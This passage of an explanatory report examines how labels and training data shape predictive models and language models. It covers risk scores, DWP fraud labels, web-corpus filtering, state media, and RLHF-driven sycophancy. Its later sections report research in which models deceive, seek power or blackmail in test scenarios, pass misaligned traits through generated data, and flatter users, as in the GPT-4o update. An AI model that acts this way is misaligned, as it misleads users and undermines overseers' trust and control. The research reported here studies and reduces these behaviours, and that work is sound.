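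Arrest data may understate the risk of assault that Black defendants pose relative to White ones, though there is ample evidence that it overstates their relative risk for drug offences. Lowering every Black defendant's score to correct for biased policing could therefore make predictions of assault worse. Fogliato and colleagues could not determine why arrest rates differ so much. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, residents may distrust the police, or departments may keep records differently. The data also leaves out unreported crimes, and victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019.

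### When an extra feature does harm

When a model is trained on a proxy target, adding a feature can help it predict the label better but predict what the user cares about worse. Engineers often take this risk by giving a model every feature they have, assuming that a useless one will do no harm.

Suppose that in two districts, Hill and Harbour, 60% of people with one previous arrest will offend again. Police catch half of these repeat offenders in Harbour and a quarter in Hill. A model that uses postcodes correctly predicts a 30% chance of rearrest in Harbour and 15% in Hill, so it ranks Harbour's residents as the greater risk. A model without postcodes gives these people the same score in both districts. It predicts rearrests less accurately, but it correctly rates them as equally likely to reoffend.

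*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that leaving a feature out of a model trained on a proxy target can reduce the model's average squared error on the real outcome. This happens if, among people who are alike in all the other features, the feature is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the real outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the feature.

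They tested the idea on a public version of the Obermeyer data, which protects patients' privacy by using artificial records with patterns similar to those in the original. Both of their models predicted cost. One used 150 features, and the other left out past costs and demographic facts, leaving 128. Whatever the size of the program, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses, and it enrolled more Black patients. A hospital whose only label is cost may therefore still be able to reduce the harm.

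Applying the rule requires some idea of how the feature relates to the real outcome, which the records usually don't include. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests, they had to simulate who would offend again. Including the location of the arrest made predictions better or worse depending on what the researchers assumed about crime in heavily policed areas.

### Mistakes and fraud in British welfare claims

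Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a welfare claim. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) writes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label for fraud. A claimant who misread a question would then get the same label as one who lied.

Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent in each of two groups. Another 3% of claims in the first group contain honest mistakes, compared with 8% in the second, perhaps because people in the second group have irregular earnings to report. In total, 5% of claims are inaccurate in the first group and 10% in the second, so a model trained to predict inaccuracy rates the second group's claims as twice as suspicious, even though fraud is equally common in both groups.

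DWP publicly describes its label more vaguely than Coston does. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, describes a system that screens requests for advance payments. DWP calls the system's output a probability of fraud but describes the label only as "historic Advances outcome data", and it withholds most other details of the training data. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the National Audit Office reported that the system learned from past claims and fraud referrals, and could flag claims containing "fraud and error". This is consistent with Coston's description, but it remains unclear exactly what the label was.

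DWP's evaluation of the system also blurs the distinction between lies and honest mistakes. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counted a referral as correct if staff then refused the payment. Staff might refuse a request because the claimant made an honest mistake. The system was 2.8 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. DWP decided to retrain the model. This may reduce needless referrals, but if the label stays the same, the model still can't learn to tell a lie from a mistake.

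### Coston's test for an impermissible target

Builders often cannot measure the real goal, but they may be able to name something the system should not predict. Coston proposes a statistical test of whether a system predicts its permitted targets better than a forbidden one, such as race. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression.

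The test takes a finished model and works as follows:

1. For each target separately, convert the model's scores into probabilities of that target, using data set aside for the purpose. This step is called calibration.
2. For each person, calculate the penalty for the error in each of these probabilities.
3. Check whether the penalties tend to be higher for the impermissible target than for the permitted ones, by more than chance would explain.

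Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades. The permitted targets were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four targets (gender and the three permitted ones) for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted target for 91% of students.

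The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 93% of the students were White. If a model gave every student the same score, calibration would convert that score into a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The average penalty would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the model would fail even though its scores contained no information about any student. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race, which failed even though its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16).

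There is better evidence that the original model's scores reveal race. Coston reports that the scores ranked a random White student higher than a random non-White student 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades higher than one without only 63% of the time. For gender the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

Even so, Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive, not as proof that a model is predicting race instead of success, because the sample may have been too small to show a real difference. COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida's courts, did not pass the test for race because its p-value was 0.0255 and passing required 0.025 or less. A model can also predict race fairly well because unequal schooling has made race and grades correlate, and Coston doesn't count that correlation alone as a failure.

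Passing the test also has limits, because people have to decide which targets to permit. If a hospital lists cost as a permitted target, a system could pass the test for race while still overlooking patients like Beth. If the hospital instead listed illness as permitted and cost as impermissible, the test would check for the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### Bias in the data or in the objective?

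Researchers disagree about how to classify the health case. Obermeyer and colleagues write that developers must change the data they feed the algorithm, "specifically, the labels we give it". *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues instead that the decisive problem was a mismatch between the target and its proxy, not model bias in the conventional sense.

The experiment with three labels supports the second description. The patients, features and training method stayed the same, and the model behaved differently because it was trained to predict a different column. Nobody had to correct a false record or find more Black patients. Changing the label changes what counts as an error in training, so the choice of label is part of the objective, even though engineers store the label with the data.

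But predicting cost put Black patients at a disadvantage only because less was spent on their care than on the care of other equally sick patients, and the data recorded that difference accurately. An engineer would have had no reason to expect a racial gap from the objective alone, and would have found no errors in the records.

This case fits Magerman's second root of bias, a mismatch with goals, better than his first. Cost was a better target for an insurer's interest in controlling spending than for the public's interest in treating the sickest people. His remedy of equal approval rates would have made things worse by taking places from Black patients.

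Changing the target is easy only if the records contain a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests because the hospital had linked its insurance claims to medical records. An insurer with only the claims would need more information about patients' health, and a court would have to find out about offences that never led to an arrest.

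## Text collected, filtered and generated for language models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The text itself supplies both the features and the labels, so whoever selects it also decides what the model is trained to predict.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The engineer said that", of which 900 continue with "he" and 100 with "she". As with the mortgage files, the model predicts best by matching the recorded shares, so it gives "she" a probability of 10%. If a filter deletes half of the "she" sentences, the probability falls to 50 in 950, or about 5%. If the developers instead include each "she" sentence three times, it rises to 300 in 1,200, or 25%. Both changes alter the prediction even though people wrote every sentence in the data. Developers delete and repeat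 text at several points between collecting it from the web and finishing the model, each time for a practical reason.

### What the crawlers find

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how machine learning researchers came to see careful annotation as slow and expensive, and turned to collecting ever larger amounts of data from the web. The goal in collecting text is volume, and the usual starting point is Common Crawl, which publishes snapshots of a large part of the web, typically every month.

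In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a well-known dataset filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They looked up the server locations of 175,000 of its web addresses and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 1,000 American addresses there were 34 in India, one in the Philippines and fewer than one in Pakistan or Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The figures understate how much people in these countries wrote, because a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent a server in Virginia, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

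### Deleting pages with a list of bad words

C4 contains about 11% of the English text in the snapshot, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its makers dropped very short pages, lines without closing punctuation, and pages that a program rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions.

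The word list was meant to remove offensive language, but a page can contain a listed word without being offensive. Dodge and colleagues clustered 100,000 of the deleted pages by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into the largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identities the team checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample they read, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. The list often removed the kind of page it was meant to, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

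The list also affected dialects unequally. It removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, as estimated by a program that classified each page's dialect. Some words on the list are insults in one community and ordinary speech in another.

These percentages can explain only part of why C4 has so little African American English, though they are often quoted as the reason. Pages in that dialect make up 0.07% of the finished corpus. If the list removed 42% of them, restoring them all would raise the share only to about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from earlier steps, from what people publish on web pages, or from the dialect program, which was trained on tweets and may miss the same dialect in more formal writing.

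### Scoring pages for quality

Deleting bad pages still leaves a lot of boilerplate and junk. When OpenAI built the language model GPT-3 in 2020, it used a classifier to score web pages by how much they resembled text that OpenAI considered good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt this filter from the published description, training it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from an equal amount of ordinary web text. The labels therefore recorded where each text came from, and "quality" meant resembling the first group.

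Those sources have their own skews. The popular articles were pages that a user of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and at least three other users had voted for. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Wikipedia has long had too few editors who are women or from rural areas.

To see whose writing the filter would score highest, the researchers rated 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban places scored higher. Each factor had a small effect on its own, but the factors tend to occur together. The average score was one percentage point higher where local homes were worth twice as much, or where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 points higher. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and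 a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 13 points higher than one in a wholly rural county, where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food. So a developer who uses this filter mostly selects for topic and formality, and the loss of rural students' writing is partly a side effect.

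A fair filter could still produce unequal results, because some text may be better training material. But this filter's scores didn't track other plausible standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, and prize-winning plays and poetry scored below amateur fan fiction. The filter served the narrower goal of selecting web text that resembled the collections developers already trusted.

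### Repeating the favoured sources

Developers then mix the filtered web text with other sources, but not in proportion to their size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore counted nearly eight times as much as an average sentence from the web. The earlier experiments with underrepresented groups also used reweighting, but here the developers gave extra weight to writers who were already prominent.

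### What later pipelines do

Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists, and many developers have since moved to classifiers that judge a whole page. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues had a language model grade pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier on those grades to sort the rest. The developers of DCLM, another large collection, trained a classifier to favour text resembling chatbot-style answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. These methods will not delete a medical page over one word, but they replace the old standard of quality with another, chosen largely because models trained on the filtered text score well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A rural teenager's account of a football game may score no better under the new standard.

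Other developers filter for different goals. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus in more than 1,000 languages. The researchers built a better program for recognising languages, because a mislabelled page never reaches the right collection. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a model for European languages, filter Russian-language text on some topics because Russian law suppresses one side of the argument. They cite Russia's restrictions on publishing about LGBT rights, which make web text on the subject a record of what is legal rather than of what Russians think. This filter has an openly political purpose, and a later section discusses who should make such choices.

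### Dialect and stereotypes in finished models

Knowing what is in the text is not enough to tell what a model learns from it. Much of the evidence compares finished models, which does not show what caused the differences between them.

Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model pretrained on C4. When asked questions such as which of two people was a bad driver, it answered more favourably about Jewish people than about Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The researchers note that they had not shown that the difference in C4 caused the difference in the model's answers.

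The best-known work on dialect has the same limit. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and in Standard American English without mentioning anyone's race. They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives or occupations as the next word. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the prompts, which include "A person who says [statement] tends to be".

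The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials they were more likely to convict its speakers or sentence them to death. Their associations were much more positive when the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people. Training on human ratings, the subject of the next section, had reduced the prejudice that models showed when race was mentioned, but had not removed their prejudice against the dialect.

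Because the study changed only the wording of the prompt, it is good evidence that dialect affects the models' judgments. It did not vary the training text, so it can't show which writing caused the effect. Deleting African American English from a corpus would plausibly make a model worse at understanding the dialect. The negative judgments more likely come from text that remains, such as other people's mockery of the dialect. Adding pages by its speakers might improve a model's understanding more than it reduces those judgments.

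*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding beyond American English. Every model tested showed negative associations with dialect speakers. Unlike in the American study, naming the speakers as dialect speakers produced more bias than the dialect itself did.

### State media in training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces government-controlled news from training text to model answers and includes a training experiment. The researchers collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or had selected for an official app. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the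 number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents naming particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the known sites would still collect most of the material.

The team continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, the model trained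 on web text still answered that China is an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy.

This is a controlled training experiment, and the comparison with other news on the same events makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the topic or the language. The experiment does not measure how strong the effect is in a commercial model, where the scripted articles are scattered among trillions of other words instead of being grouped at the end of training.

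The evidence on commercial models comes from comparing the answers of finished models. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions about China, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language, models also tended to answer more favourably about the government in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues repeated these comparisons on newer models, with similar results. They acknowledge that ordinary patriotism among people writing in a language could produce some of the same pattern. The experiment with Llama 2 is the main reason to think that state control contributes.

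A larger audit, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), identified 118 million articles from state-funded or state-run outlets in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. These outlets include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls. Among the English articles, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

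Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so the totals do not show a flood of propaganda. Multiplying the shares gives the following.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets gained a little, while independent ones almost vanished. Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to publishers opting out of web crawlers. A broadcaster that blocks crawlers to protect its work also removes its reporting from the training data, and a government that wants its message to spread has no reason to block them. The percentages depend on how outlets are classified. The team applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels recently changed to count the American agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the rise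 is from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, more than half of them from controlled outlets, 7.8% in Belarusian, and 6.8% in Māori, all from independent broadcasters. Removing all state media would therefore deprive Māori speakers of some of the best text available in their language. For Chinese, the audit's figure is only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, because it counts pages on the outlets' own websites and misses copies on other sites.

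### Stories about AI

Training several models from scratch on different text is the most direct way to find out whether the content changes their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) to test whether web text full of scheming machines might teach models to behave like them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model received ordinary web text, and another received web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

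The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against its developers' intentions. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below, but the team wrote none for the second set.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
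|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between two options would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text already scored close to that, and the documents about badly behaved AI moved it to about 50%, which is weak evidence that they taught it to misbehave. The fall to 9% is far more convincing, especially since it extended to situations the documents had not described. Adding good examples also worked better than deleting bad ones, since a model trained without examples of a dilemma has little to draw on when it faces one.

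It is less certain whether such effects last. After further training to follow instructions, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model given bad examples also made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning what bad behaviour looks like may make it easier to train away.

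OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The difference on the original questions was smaller but still present. After training in mathematical reasoning and coding, the versions given good examples and those given bad ones behaved about equally well in realistic conversations and tasks.

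Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on generated texts about the principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to follow, together with stories about admirable AI. In a test with a fictional scenario, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, down from 65%. Similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI used only Tice's fictional scenarios and did no safety training afterwards, so the two companies' results may differ because of the documents, the later training or the tests.

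A September 2026 experiment suggests that later data can easily override earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping business in which a model had to choose crews. They trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first, and the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter as before.

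Pretraining text therefore seems to matter most where later training gives no guidance or ambiguous guidance. A developer who asks a model what it values could easily miss the change in how it acts.

### When models write the data

The documents in these experiments are synthetic data, the third source on Magerman's list. Tice's team used six language models to write nearly 15 million of them. Synthetic text also enters training sets by accident. Google's patent search supplied more text to C4 than any other website, and it uses machine translation for foreign patents, which introduces mistakes.

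Developers who use synthetic data to teach a model their preferred answers also pass on the flaws of the model that generated it. Kutasov and colleagues found this when they had Claude write advice for people facing ethical dilemmas and trained another model on the results. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests when Claude's answers were left unrevised, and in about 1% when Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

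Omissions are harder to notice than poor answers. Suppose one document in a set of 1,000 is in a rare dialect, and a generator reproduces every kind of document at its recorded rate, so each new document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the dialect. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none is in the dialect. A model trained only on those documents then has no examples of the dialect to learn from, and neither does any model after that. Even though no generator is biased against the dialect, there is about a 73% chance that it has disappeared after five generations if each model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the one before.

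Text generators usually favour likely outputs, which makes rare kinds of text even rarer. One common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them. With two kinds of text at 90% and 10%, and each model trained on the previous one's output, the rarer kind falls to about 1.2% after one generation and 0.015% after two.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this collapse in mathematical models and in a small language model repeatedly retrained on text generated by its predecessor. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations became more repetitive and nonsensical. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) found that in chains of image models, accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups could all decline even when the original data was balanced. Choosing each new batch of training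 data to represent every group reduced the harm.

The main objection is that developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large as after the first. If each generation instead trains on the original data plus everything generated since, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation size. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the real data was kept. Shumailov's team had itself found much less damage when it kept 10% of the original text.

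This reply is more persuasive about average error than about rare groups. In the dialect example, keeping the original 1,000 documents ensures that the one document in the dialect is never lost. But if nine generated sets of the same size are added, none containing the dialect, its share falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A developer can prevent this by giving the real examples more weight, but that requires knowing which documents are real and which groups are at risk, and text scraped from the web doesn't reliably show either.

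Checking generated data for visible faults may not stop one model's traits from passing to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The same method passed on misaligned behaviour. Transfer generally failed when the two models had different starting points, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of one model's internal settings rather than meaning that any model could learn. A company that uses its current model to write data for a sibling model is therefore more exposed to this risk than one that uses an unrelated model.

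*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related case in GPT-4.1. Researchers collected self-descriptions from a version that had become misaligned after training on unpopular artistic tastes. Training the original model on those descriptions made it misaligned too, mainly in tasks where it took actions. Descriptions from an ordinary version had no similar effect. A careful reader might have caught some of the problem in this text because it was about the model itself, but nobody could have caught it in the lists of numbers.

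## Ratings collected from people

After pretraining, a language model may follow a question with a good answer, an insult or another question, because all of these follow questions on the web. To make the model a useful chatbot, developers train it further on preference data, records of which answers people rated higher. The raters' choices serve as the labels, so their tastes, instructions and mistakes influence what the model learns.

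### How choices become a score

A typical rater reads a user's question and two answers, then picks the better one. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million such comparisons for one of its chatbots and gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Raters are often paid workers whom developers find through contractors or crowdwork websites. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that raters generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to favour. A company that tells raters to prefer cautious answers may get a cautious chatbot even if the raters themselves like bold answers. Users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, by contrast, rate answers to their own questions and follow no guidelines.

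Raters can choose only among the answers on offer. If both answers to a question about ageing parents assume that the parents will live alone, a rater who thinks they should move in with their children cannot record that view. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 21 leading models showed much less variety in preferences than people in five countries did. Raters also make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

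People cannot rate every answer a chatbot might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If 100 raters each compare A and B once and 55 choose A, the best-fitting difference is about 0.2. It would be the same whether the other 45 firmly prefer B or all 100 find A and B almost equally good.

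### How training enlarges a small tilt

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the formula for the ideal result:

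new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers, but the textbook shows that the most common method of this kind has the same objective.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so its score is 0.2 higher. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, given how often it agreed before.

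| Strength of the push (β) | Model agreed 50% of the time before | Model agreed 1% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% |

Optimizing a model strongly for raters' preferences turns a slight preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model's output. A model that was already confident in the correct answer changes less, but strong enough optimization affects it too.

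Random mistakes by raters weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. Suppose 30% of raters click at random and 70% of the rest prefer the correction. The correction then wins 64% of comparisons instead of 70%, so training still pushes the model towards the truth. When raters share a bias, hiring more raters with the same bias only measures it more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could bias many raters in the same direction at once. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

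Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They prove that training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when, among the answers it already gives, agreement is positively correlated with e^(β × score), where β is how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. When β is small, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average score than other answers.

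Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without making the trained model more sycophantic. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. Its small leads in the first nine add up to 3.6 points of score, but it trails by 4.6 points in the tenth. The correcting answers therefore score higher on average, so weak optimization toward higher scores would make the model less sycophantic.

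To see how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, the team took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then generated several answers from a model and automatically selected the highest-scoring one. As the number of generated answers grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

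This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies any bias in the scores, but weaker evidence that raters caused the bias, because the experiment did not examine the ratings used to train the reward models. To link the bias to raters, Shapira and colleagues rely on earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

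They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers that the model agrees with false beliefs no more often than before. In the example with two answers, the deduction is 0.2. The correction is hard to apply because a program has to detect agreement, which may be implicit, and a model in training can learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

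In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment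 and reported no experiment that separates the changes, so the case does not show that thumbs data alone was responsible.

A hypothetical example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. A flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 1 point higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.08 lower. If the main signal's weight drops to 80%, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.04 higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

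OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The new version's results on standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable user data and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it had the same weakness as the training data. A bank has the same problem when it tests its model against its clerks' past decisions.

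A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer when they read it. That person may want good advice on whether to leave a job, but may not learn for a year whether they got it. Answers can also affect other people. A man who is furious with his brother may reward a chatbot for taking his side, though his family would be better off if it calmed him down. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

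OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so in Magerman's terms, the clicks seem to have matched neither the company's goals nor society's.

### What people reward in a conversation

A large experiment has since found a similar effect outside OpenAI. It builds on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which holds data from 1,500 people in 75 countries, collected in late 2023. Participants earned £9 an hour, chose their own topics and rated answers from 21 language models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no definition of a good answer.

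Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a small Llama model on these ratings and invited 530 of the participants back to compare versions without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the versions trained on ratings, and rated the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings 4.3 points above the original model on a 100-point scale. But when another language model graded the conversations on 10-point scales, answers from the versions trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the original's for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user. They were also longer and scored 0.46 points higher for specificity.

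Participants rewarded all of these traits. With length and the other traits held equal, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity and 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. Multiplying these figures by the changes in the model suggests that its gain in specificity added about 2.2 points to its ratings and its gain in sycophancy about 1.1. Training on ratings therefore taught the model both a useful trait and a doubtful one, and a total score can't show how much each contributed. The experiment did not follow participants afterwards, so it is unknown whether the sycophancy harmed anyone.

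### Noise or real disagreement

All this assumes that raters have preferences to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often do not. One participant in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, someone gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

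The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of the requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

Their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped the majority for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11 requests. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

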